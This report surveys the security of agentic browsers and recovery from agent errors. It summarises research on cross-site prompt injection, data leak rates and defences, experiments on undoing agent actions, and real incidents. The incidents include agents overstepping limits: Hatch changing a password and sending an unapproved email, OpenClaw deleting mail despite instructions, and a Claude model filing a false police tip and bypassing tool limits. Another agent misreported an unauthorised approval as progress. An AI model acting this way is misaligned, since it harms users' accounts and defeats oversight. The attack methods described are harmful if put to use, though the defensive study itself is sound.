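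| Product | Reads embedded frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
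| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four meet the conditions for an attack across sites, because an agent that can read another site's content and type into a page can carry information from one to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this kind of theft on Atlas, which OpenAI has since retired. In one version, an embedded frame obtained content from the page around it, as if an advertisement on a mail site had read the user's email. In the other, the outer page obtained content from the frame, which is less of a threat in practice because sensitive sites usually refuse to appear inside other pages or don't show private content there.

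For the other three products, the researchers showed only that the conditions existed. They found no injection that worked, though they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. In a simple test, they told each agent to do what a page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode did so, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Refusing a crude attempt doesn't show how an agent would respond to a skilled attacker. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it had no complete injection attack. That is a fair description of the work, but it doesn't answer the main point, which is that when an agent can carry data between sites, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists injection.

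Claude for Chrome can run its own code inside a page, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider the most dangerous ability an agent could have. It also read text in a password field that the screen showed only as dots, as did Atlas in Agent Mode. Password managers that type a login directly into the page therefore keep the password from the model only if the agent can't read the page while the password is still in the field.

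The researchers also found that some agents mixed up what they had read on different sites. When asked which animals a fictional person liked, Comet combined answers from several pages and earlier conversations. A false page could therefore make later answers wrong, even without a prompt injection. An agent that once visited a fake banking site might later give the user that site's phone number as the bank's. Always-on agents may be more prone to this because they remember more.

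Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion. The security firm demonstrated data theft in agentic browsers but did not name the products because the companies declined to coordinate on disclosure. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents.

### How often data crosses between sites

The Washington study shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leaked private information. In each run, the agent first did a task involving private information on an imitation site, such as a bank or a pharmacy. It then did an ordinary task on a second imitation site, such as Reddit or a Google Form, where an attacker had placed text. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly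 the information the attacker wanted into the second site.

The researchers paired ten kinds of private site with five kinds of destination, and ran Atlas and Comet three times per model on each of the 50 pairs. Adding up their results shows that Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked in 92 of 150 (61%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 (67%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three runs are too few to compare individual pairs, but the totals show a serious weakness.

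Atlas leaked far more often on Google Forms (29 of 30 runs) than on GitHub (12 of 30). One likely reason is that forms exist to collect information, so a request for personal details looks normal there. An attacker can also own the whole form, but may control only a comment on GitHub.

Private data sometimes moved from one site to another without an attacker. When a page contained an embedded frame from another site and the user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to type a summary of the page into that page, it copied the frame's private content every time. Data never moved between the sites by accident when the agent visited them one after the other.

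Wang and colleagues then added a safeguard to BrowserOS. It labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data. If the agent is about to type the data into a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. The safeguard eliminated the leaks in their tests, slowed the browser by 2% to 6%, and did not measurably reduce its success on ordinary tasks.

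This safeguard would still be a problem for unattended runs. To pay the electrician, the agent has to read an amount in the mailbox and type it on the electrician's site. That kind of transfer triggers the question, and at night nobody would answer it. The user could approve certain pairs of sites in advance, but an attacker who controlled text on the approved destination could then get past the safeguard.

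### Tricks designed for people

Attackers can also use methods other than injection. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* examines attacks that predate AI agents, such as deceptive pages that trick people into clicking. The researchers listed 20 attacks, some from the ordinary web and some specific to language models, and implemented 18 of them. They found that ten of the older web threats can return, often in a more damaging form, when an agent acts on a page's content.

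Fourteen of the attacks also worked when repeated on four major language models from several companies. This suggests that switching to another company's model wouldn't solve the problem. The counts are of types of attack, so they don't show how often any one succeeds.

The result also shows a gap in defences that check only for hidden instructions. A deceptive page may contain no instructions to the AI, only a misleading button that a hurried person might also press. An agent that ignores every command on the page could still click the button because that looks like the next step of its task.

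### What developers report

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt-injection scenarios. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62%, and instructions alone reduced this to 47%. The final model, which OpenAI had trained to resist injections, was susceptible in 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and found only one truly concerning. A separate monitor caught it, and watch mode also covered it.

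The monitor paused Operator when it suspected an injection on the screen. It caught 99% of 77 attempts collected from testers, up from 79% before an update that OpenAI made in a single day after testers discovered new attacks. The quick update is encouraging, but nobody can measure how many unknown attacks the monitor still missed.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. If such alarms were independent, a task with 100 screens would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. A person at the computer could dismiss the warning in seconds, but an overnight task would stop until morning. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a much larger test of injection detectors, compared 16 models on 38,675 pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an attack. Even leading models raised many false alarms, which suggests that the problem is general.

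For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI split the results by type of attack. The figures below show how often the model resisted, so higher is better.

| Test | Operator, original model | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, artificial examples | – | – | 99.5% |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from testers | 82% | 89% | 95% |
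| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent resisted irrelevant instructions better than Operator did, but it was slightly worse than the o3 version of Operator at resisting both kinds of data theft. The last row is the most relevant to logged-in accounts because, in those tests, the agent has to collect the information itself, perhaps from another site where the user is signed in. ChatGPT agent failed a third of them. OpenAI tested the model without the monitors, confirmations and watch mode that also protected users.

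OpenAI gives no such rates in its launch summary for GPT-6 Astra, saying only that Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim is consistent with Astra's better results in the tests without an attacker, but users can't tell from it whether one attack in ten succeeds against Astra or one in a thousand.

### Why the rates don't form a trend

Operator's 23% failure rate and ChatGPT agent's 5% come from different test scenarios, so they don't show that agents became almost five times safer in six months. OpenAI chose Operator's 31 scenarios because older versions of its model had failed them, and it drew the later ones from new testing. The original Operator resisted 77% of the attacks in the first set and between 58% and 82% in the later sets. Because the model was the same, those differences come from the tests.

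Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker puts more effort into them. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one agent leaked data from an airline site to Reddit in 42% of runs, and in 84% after the researchers used software to make the attacks more effective. A company that tests a new model only against old attacks may therefore report an improvement that a determined attacker could soon undo.

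The program around the model also affects how safe an agent is. *Harness Matters* (2026) notes that findings about web agents are often tied to the specific agent tested. The same model may be safer in one browser than in another because browsers show it different parts of the page or give it different instructions.

Even a reliable rate would need careful interpretation, because small chances of failure add up over many attacks and attackers can choose the type that works best. A score of 99.5% on one test gives limited assurance if the same agent scores 67% on another.

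### Which damage can the user repair?

What a successful attack costs depends on what the agent did. In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the main outcomes fall roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Usual class | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A private setting or document changed | R1, restorable | Put back the old version, if the site kept one and no outsider saw the change |
| An unwanted purchase | R2 or R3 | Cancel or return it, depending on the seller |
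| A message sent in the user's name | R4, irreversible | Send a correction |
| Private information disclosed | R4, irreversible | Limit the consequences |
| An outsider given access to the account | R3, hard to recover | Remove the access; anything already copied is gone |

Disclosure is the hardest case because some leaked information, such as a medical history, can't be replaced the way a card number can. The user may not even know what left the account, since copying information doesn't change the mailbox.

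The risk of newly granted access is easier to miss, because the access looks easy to reverse. Many services let an account holder give another application access to the account by pressing a button on a consent screen. That access remains after the agent has finished. Removing it may take only a minute, but until then whoever controls the application can keep reading and copying the account's data.

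Hossen tested whether web content could lead an agent to grant this kind of access. He used agents built on an open-source framework with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user wanted only a summary of a page. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete some setup work, and the attacker supplied the address where the service would send the account's future billing events. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs that had no defence. It never went through in 92 runs where harmless text replaced the attack.

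In one run, the agent described the approval in its final report as progress that had cleared an obstacle. Someone who reads such a report in the morning has little reason to check the account's permissions, so the access could remain for months.

These results don't translate directly into a rate for commercial products. Hossen's test server required no login or further confirmation, and it recorded approvals without handing over real data. Claude in Chrome is also supposed to ask before it grants an authorisation. However, approval prompts did not stop every attack in the demonstrations summarised in PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*.

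The first of Hossen's two defences was an instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, but only one of ten did on a version of the pages that labelled the parties more clearly. A developer who had tested only that version would have thought the instruction worked well.

The second defence was a check at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises, such as access for one named application to one named account, and it rejects anything else. With this check, the agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. It accepted the request in all 73 runs in which the user's task had named it. When a page asked for access to a different account from the one in the task, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve it in all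 five runs, and the check stopped it each time.

This defence suits unattended runs because it doesn't need anyone to answer questions at night. But the user has to be specific, because a task such as "finish the setup" doesn't authorise any particular address, and the service would reject even a legitimate one. Websites would also have to support the check, and an ordinary login doesn't give them a list of what the user asked for.

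### Are browser agents ready for the public?

"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in a University of Washington news release, adding that even fairly experienced users shouldn't trust them with a browser that holds their email or bank logins. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid these browsers for now. The work was partly funded by gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, one of the seven products. Edge avoided the main problem with embedded frames, but it was also the only product that read tabs from other sites without asking.

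OpenAI justified releasing Operator by arguing that training, the monitor and confirmations can together protect users even though each one sometimes fails. OpenAI first offered Operator to a small group to learn from real use. It also acknowledged that many of the safeguards were machine-learning models, and that making such models resist deliberate attacks remained an unsolved problem.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner and OpenAI all want several layers of defence, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its models are immune to these attacks. They disagree about whether the layers are good enough while the browser places no firm limit on what a misled agent can reach. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want the browser to separate the agent's work on different sites and to reserve some sensitive actions for real people.

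A second layer of defense helps more when the layers fail independently. If 23% of attacks succeeded against Operator and the monitor independently missed 1%, only about 0.2% would get past both. But the model and the monitor read the same screen, and an attacker who knows about both can look for text that misleads both. In OpenAI's test, Operator resisted the one attempt the monitor missed, which is a good sign but only a single case.

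Products also differ in how many layers of protection they have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, found that Comet, once started by a user, ran on its own without the approval steps that ChatGPT agent had for sensitive operations. The survey found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent.

For unattended runs, the Washington position is the stronger one, because the layers of defence that need a person are missing. That leaves the model, the automatic checks and any limits the developer has set on access. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote, Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks, and Google was limiting Gemini to sites related to the task. They noted that it was unclear how Google's software decided which sites were related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

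Stricter limits also make an agent less useful. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product in the Washington tests because it receives only the text of a page the user chooses to summarise. It can't handle the jobs people would leave an agent to do overnight, such as answering email or paying bills.

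## Experiments on undoing what an agent did

After an agent makes a mistake or follows instructions on a hostile page, somebody has to repair the account. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in their survey of always-on agents, so the evidence on repair is thin. Researchers have tested rollback on files, databases, browser tabs, simulated office software and a few live websites. No published experiment appears to have reversed an agent's changes in a real person's account.

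### Restoring a file that a colleague has edited

Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the five reversibility classes, also tested whether some common ways of undoing an action work. In their simplest experiment, a program saves a copy of a private text file, then an agent edits the file. In some trials, another person also edits it before anyone tries to undo the agent's change.

The experiments compared three methods of undoing an agent's change to a file. The crudest overwrites the current file with the copy saved before the agent's edit. A more careful method restores that copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. If the agent and a later writer changed the same line, the merge stops and leaves the file for a person to sort out.

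| After the agent's edit | Write the saved copy back | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stops; both edits remain | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stops; current file remains | Stops; current file remains |

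Each cell covers four files that differed only in their characters and line endings, and the four always gave the same result. In a further scenario, the program could not save a copy, so the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. This makes 48 observations, but far fewer than 48 independent tests.

Undoing an edit can mean returning the file to its earlier state, or removing the agent's mistake while keeping other people's later changes. The two have the same result only if nobody else has changed the file since the agent's edit. Korth and colleagues' definition of sound compensation requires the second, because it compares the result with what the others would have produced on their own.

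The conflict matters more for unattended runs, because a colleague has more time to add something before the user returns. Many online documents have a command that restores an earlier version of the whole page. Like the bluntest method, it removes the colleague's changes from the current text, though the version history usually keeps them. Methods that stop when they find a later edit are safer, and a user who is undoing things in the morning is there to decide what to do.

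### Undo commands that leave something behind

Waghmare and Sufi next tested undo in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files, and SQLite, a small database. They ran six existing tools in 16 scenarios, each with two samples of text, and got identical results when they repeated all the tests.

An agent records its work in Git as a "commit". The documented way to undo one is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back by one commit and leaves the files unchanged. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything the researchers measured. But when the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the history and the files but not the markers Git uses to recognize a merge in progress. Git would then record the next commit as an ordinary one, and the history would not show that two lines of work had been joined.

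The reset also failed when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. The reset counts back from the latest commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's mistake in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this failure.

In SQLite, the natural way to undo creating a table is to delete it. If a colleague had added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroyed that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have counted this as a perfect undo. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created a small internal table to track the numbering, which remained, empty, after the deletion. Because of this residue, the researchers class creating a table as compensable (R2) rather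 than restorable.

The database's rollback command could not undo a changed value because the tool had already finished the transaction by the time it returned a result. The program could undo the change by saving the old value and restoring it only where the current value was still the one the agent had written. This left edits to other rows alone and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

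A browser agent could easily copy this method. Suppose it raises a product's price from £40 to £45 by mistake. Before restoring £40, it would check that the page still shows £45, since a different price means somebody has already dealt with it. Another person could still change the price in the short gap between the check and the save. Waghmare and Sufi made all their changes one after another, so they did not test such collisions.

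### Closed tabs and lost drafts

An agent cleaning up after a task may close a tab that contains a half-written reply. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the text could be recovered by putting two sample drafts into five kinds of editor, closing the tab, and trying to restore the drafts in Chromium (the open-source browser that Chrome is based on), Firefox and Safari.

| How the page keeps the draft | Open the address again, any browser | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari |
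|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Restored | Lost |
| Session storage | Lost | Restored | Lost |
| Local storage, saved at every change | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Local storage, first edit only | First edit only | Restored | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Opening the address again loads a fresh copy of the page, with only the data the page itself saved. Session storage belongs to a single tab, so a new tab can't use it. Local storage belongs to the website within one browser profile and remains after the tab closes. Reopening a closed tab also uses the browser's own record of that tab, which in Chromium and Firefox includes text the user typed into ordinary text boxes. A rich-text editor is usually an editable part of the page instead of a form field, which is probably why none of the browsers restored its text.

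Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same profile restored only what the page had saved in local storage. Restarting with a fresh profile restored nothing, so an agent whose remote browser starts from a clean profile each time would lose the whole draft. The draft survived in every trial in which the researchers left the tab open, so a sensible rule for agents is to leave any tab with unsent text alone.

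The difference between Safari and the other two browsers may not come from the browsers alone. The researchers operated Safari through its normal desktop windows but controlled the others with automation software, and the profiles differed. They used local test pages with invented text, and did not test logins, drafts saved on a server or anything sent over a network. Most webmail services save drafts on their own servers, so closing a tab there would probably lose less text than these results suggest.

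Waghmare and Sufi chose all of these cases to test particular claims about undo. Their preprint's results show that some documented undo commands fail in ordinary circumstances, but the results can't be used to estimate what share of undo attempts would fail on real websites.

### Going back on a website

Restoring an environment is fast when the software controls all of it. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions, rolled back file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working context together with its environment, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts for the agent to learn from. That memory would help the agent in the earlier example, which emails a client, returns to a nine o'clock checkpoint and forgets the email. But systems like these cannot restore a website's data, because it is on somebody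 else's computer.

In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested a limited form of rollback on live websites, in which the agent only returns to an earlier page. The agent saves the address of each page it visits. After every action, a language model judges whether the agent has gone wrong. If so, the model chooses an earlier page and the browser loads its address. With Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks from 20.9% to 24.1% on one benchmark and from 38.1% to 44.3% on another. Another model gained 2.8 points on the first benchmark, well beyond the variation between repeated runs, and 2.3 points on the second, within that variation.

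Loading an earlier address changes the page the agent sees but doesn't undo its actions. If the agent has put the wrong sofa in the basket, the sofa stays there when the agent returns to the search results. Zhang and colleagues tested only navigation tasks, and they acknowledge that irreversible changes can make it impossible to go back on many real sites.

*WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that tries to tell which actions can be undone. It looks at a button's label before clicking, then checks the type of request the browser sent. GET requests normally fetch a page, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the click changed data, the agent treats it as irreversible, discards the earlier pages it saved and continues its search from the current page.

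This is a prudent way to search, but it does not repair anything. The request type is only a rough guide, since some sites use POST for an ordinary search and some links change a setting with GET. It could still help on the web, where nobody can list every button in advance and rate its reversibility. A browser could hold back any request that looks like a change until a check had approved it, even if the agent had misread the button.

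*PrecogUI* (2026), which covers agents that operate app interfaces, likewise separates getting back to a familiar screen from undoing an effect. Its agent uses controls such as Back, Close and Home, then checks the screen to confirm that it has returned. When the agent went back or restored a checkpoint, it then resumed successfully in 69.7% to 73.1% of episodes. The tests left out purchases and messages because these could have had real effects. This was responsible, but the success rates therefore exclude the actions users would most want to be able to undo.

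### Can an agent find its own way back?

Desktop programs have no page address to reload, so an agent that makes a mistake in one must click its way back. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on simulated Linux and Windows computers.

The researchers considered an agent to have returned to an earlier state if the same later actions would have the same results from there. Comparing screenshots is not enough, because a changed settings file may not show on the screen. To test this, they took runs in which an agent had completed its task and replayed the clicks several times, keeping only runs that succeeded every time. They then stopped at an intermediate step and let the agent continue until it made an error. After the agent tried to return, they replayed the remaining clicks from the original run. The attempt counted as a success if the clicks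 still completed the task and the screen also matched.

When the agents carried on with their task after the error, they rarely returned to the earlier state. The strongest open model, EvoCUA-32B, did so less than 1% of the time. When the researchers told the agents to return and showed them the target screen, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained most, and models with extra training in computer tasks gained least, perhaps because that training covers only how to move forward.

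Recovery had little effect on how many tasks the agents finished. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 38.8% to 41.6%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 17.3% to 15.7% and EvoCUA-32B from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, most of these differences could be chance. A poor recovery can do harm, though. In one example, an agent changing a font believed it had returned to the font menu and tried to scroll through it, but a terminal window was covering the menu.

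These results probably overstate how well an unattended agent would recover, because the agent in the recovery test was told where to return to. An agent working overnight would first have to notice that something was wrong, which the agent that overpaid the electrician never did.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a service that carries out a request, but the agent never receives confirmation. The agents handled tasks such as payments and customer records through named tools rather than a browser. The researchers ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with the fault, to distinguish agents that couldn't recover from agents that couldn't do the task at all.

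Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5% of tasks. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. An agent that simply retried duplicated the action in 53.3% of all its trials. This is the same kind of harm as the double payments Zheng and colleagues produced by restoring an agent from a checkpoint.

Attaching a reference number to each request reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 test workflows used services that checked the numbers. Those three workflows produced no duplicates. In five workflows with no protection, retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials.

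Keeping a local log hardly helped either, with duplicates in 51.7% of trials. The agent could see in the log that it had sent a request, but this version of the system could not check with the service whether the request had gone through, so it often tried again. Browser agents can usually check by opening the account's payment history.

The main study used two small open models, much weaker than those in commercial agents, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models showed the same gap between performance on ordinary tasks and on recovery. The rate of duplicates also depended heavily on whether the service recognised repeated requests. A better model might check before retrying, but it could not make a shop reject a duplicate order.

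*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, a system that pairs each step with a compensating step to offset it, for relying on a language model to find the details that the compensating step needs. To cancel a hotel, for instance, the agent needs the right booking number, and a model that makes one up might cancel a different booking or none. Compensation is also hard to test. One benchmark in the paper's evaluation could not be used to study side effects because it contained only read-only queries.

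### A control panel with a rollback button

Yang and colleagues tested recovery as part of TaskVM, their prototype for supervising agents. Most agent interfaces show a plan or a conversation, whereas TaskVM shows the things the task affects, the value each should end up with, the facts that must stay the same, and what the applications currently display. In their example, a user postpones a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight the user has already booked must not.

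The agent clicks and types in the applications, and a separate model call checks the result in new screenshots. The user can pause the agent, change the goal, save a checkpoint or roll back. To roll back, TaskVM goes through its record of completed steps and reverses them with ordinary clicks where it can.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks in a simulated set of applications. An agent working directly from screenshots did so in 18, and one that planned first did so in 17. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, though that matters less for unattended jobs.

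In the tests that required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in four of six trials and the other agents in none of eight. The others had no restore command, so the comparison mainly shows that having one helps. Two failures in six is a poor record for a command that people would use only when something had already gone wrong. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, the only failure was also in a rollback, caused by a timing conflict between a signing window and the click that confirmed it.

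The researchers also asked 37 people to supervise an agent with TaskVM and with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded agent behaviour. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times with the chat. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks were in tasks that hadn't called for one.

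However, participants' own interventions succeeded equally often with the two interfaces, in 18 of 35 scored cases by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues read the equal rates as a check that the recorded runs favoured neither interface. The study therefore offers no evidence that people made better corrections with TaskVM, though they felt more in control and used undo more often. More frequent use could be a drawback if the undo is unreliable.

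Fourteen participants later returned to try their own tasks with a live model. The applications were again simulated, with invented contacts, and there was no comparison interface. Those who returned had earlier found TaskVM much less tiring than the chat, while those who did not return had seen almost no difference. Two of the 14 asked the system to save checkpoints automatically wherever a failure was likely. Automatic saving suits unattended work, since nobody is there to save a checkpoint by hand.

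### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Undo works only under certain conditions, so a rule that lets an agent take any restorable action depends on judging those conditions correctly. Waghmare and Sufi tested their own approval rule on 2,158 recorded runs, all produced by one older model. Of these, 1,046 came from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, and 1,112 came from tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service.

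Of 949 runs with a planted attack, 47 achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of these and excluded the rest. Their rule caught all 29 actions, while the read/write rule caught 18. The two rules caused almost the same number of pauses in harmless runs.

The researchers' rule, which they call a session guard, stopped the extra 11 only because it treated a page fetch as a possible leak. A fetch can send data as well as read it, because the address that the agent requests can itself contain data. If the agent opens an address on an attacker's site that ends with a customer's name, the attacker receives the name. When the researchers instead counted page fetches as ordinary reading, the session guard also stopped only 18.

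The paper's breakdown by setting shows that all 11 extra attacks took place in a single simulated workplace chat. The guard also caused more pauses in harmless runs there, 47 compared with 34 for the read/write rule, but four fewer in the simulated office. In banking, travel, airline, retail and telecom tasks, the two rules caused the same number of pauses in harmless runs. The guard therefore seems useful for agents that handle both private conversations and links from strangers, but these runs provide little evidence that it helps elsewhere.

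Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy of a file before the agent added text to it, so that the addition could be undone. Of 59 such additions, 15 met the conditions, and all 15 files were restored exactly. In the harmless runs, though, this removed only one of the 1,904 pauses. Saved copies would reduce interruptions more if they covered the changes agents make most often, such as edits to customer records, but that would usually require the website's cooperation.

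A replay can't show what would have happened after a pause, because the recorded agent carries on as if nobody had refused and no user decides whether to approve. The result also depends on how the researchers themselves classified each recorded action. Their wider list of ratings was only partly checked, by one coauthor with AI help.

An agent left alone overnight can't finish a job if it has to stop and wait for an answer. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a pause under the session guard and 118 under the read/write rule, so about 85% would have stopped at least once under either rule. A less strict rule that paused only for high-severity actions would have let 312 finish without a pause, but it missed 20 of the 29 attacks.

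## Incidents in real accounts and on live websites

Researchers have tested undo mostly on files and accounts they controlled. When an agent makes a mistake in a real mailbox or on someone else's website, repair also depends on whether anyone notices. Most of the cases made public by autumn 2026 come from Meta's trial of a personal agent on its own staff and Anthropic's tests of its models on public websites.

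### Employees' accounts at Meta

Hatch was Meta's internal codename for an agent that could book restaurants, shop and manage an inbox. Employees tested it in the summer of 2026 and logged cases in which it acted without permission, which the technology news site The Information reported in September. Kumari retells the main ones in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, and Shopifreaks' *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026) adds some detail. Hatch changed the password of one employee's account on a health-tracking website. It sent an email that a tester had told it to get approved first. When another tester wanted a hotel booking, Hatch instead moved that person's Chase Travel points into an account with the hotel chain Hyatt. It also steered an employee towards placing an order on a scam website.

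The accounts were real and belonged to the people testing the agent. Kumari doesn't say whether anyone was watching, how soon the testers noticed, or whether they reversed the effects, so the chances of reversing them can only be judged from the actions themselves.

Hatch changed the password after accessing the employee's Gmail. Many websites email a reset link to the account holder, so anyone who can read that email can choose a new password. Hatch may well have used such a link, because Meta reportedly later built a vault for reset links and two-factor codes. If so, an agent with access to a mailbox can get into accounts that the user never signed in to for it, even if it is kept away from the user's other open sessions. The employee could presumably have regained the account through the same mailbox after a failed login revealed the change.

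The email is the clearest case of a confirmation step failing. The tester had asked to see it first, but Hatch sent it without showing them, and nobody could take it back.

The points are a less obvious case. Loyalty schemes generally don't let customers reclaim points they have moved to a partner, so the tester probably still had their value but could spend them only at Hyatt. Moving points to a hotel chain is also a legitimate first step in paying for a room there, so Hatch may have begun a sensible plan and stopped halfway. A saga, which repairs a half-finished task by offsetting each completed step, would fail here because the scheme has no way to move the points back.

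Hatch gave the employee bad advice about the scam website and left the employee to place the order. An approval rule gives little protection in such a case, because the person approving the purchase relies on the agent's judgement of the shop.

According to Kumari, The Information also reported that Meta had built a "hard gate" that makes Hatch pause and ask for approval before certain sensitive actions, and had added checks for fraudulent websites.

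Hatch is probably the product that Meta released as Muse. On 24 August, Meta planned to launch Hatch within weeks, according to The Information's *Ai Agent Hatch* page, and Muse followed in September with much the same abilities and its own credential store. The link is inferred from timing and features, and Kumari uses only the codename. Even if the two are the same, the logged cases involve a pre-release version, and all of them trace back to one outlet's reporting. They are a reason to check what Muse does with a mailbox, but they can't show how the released product behaves.

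### An inbox and an internal forum

One documented loss with a released product also involved someone at Meta, the company's director of safety and alignment, who was using the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that she asked it to review her email and recommend what to delete and what to archive, and explicitly told it to confirm before acting. OpenClaw began deleting messages anyway.

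She had asked only for recommendations and had also asked for a confirmation, and either instruction should have ruled out the deletions. She noticed them herself and wrote about them publicly. She may have been able to recover the messages, depending on how OpenClaw deleted them, because many mailboxes keep deleted mail in a trash folder for a while.

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, The Information reported. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which let engineers see internal data about employees and users without permission for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident at the second-highest level of its severity scale. It said that nobody had mishandled user data, and there was reportedly no evidence that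 anyone had exploited the access.

This was a workplace tool, not a browser agent in a personal account, and the employee told The Information that other security issues had added to the severity. The incident still shows that undoing an agent's own action can do little to help. Deleting the forum post would not have removed the access, because a person had already changed something else because of the post.

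Losses among ordinary customers are harder to document. Someone whose agent orders the wrong lamp will probably send it back, and the shop and the agent's developer may never learn that the order was a mistake. The stories that spread tend to come from people with an audience, such as a safety director at a large AI company.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a set of cases from its own testing and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data.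 Most happened in automated tests, where no user's account was at risk, and Anthropic learned of them afterwards from transcripts, the stored records of what each model did.

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Late in the evening of 18 July, it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which had a form for tips. Haiku submitted a tip in which it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

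The website marked the tip as spam and it never reached investigators, so the harm was avoided without anyone having to undo anything. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it's unclear whether a slightly better-written tip would have got through. If it had, detectives might have spent days on it, and a correction in October would not have recovered that time.

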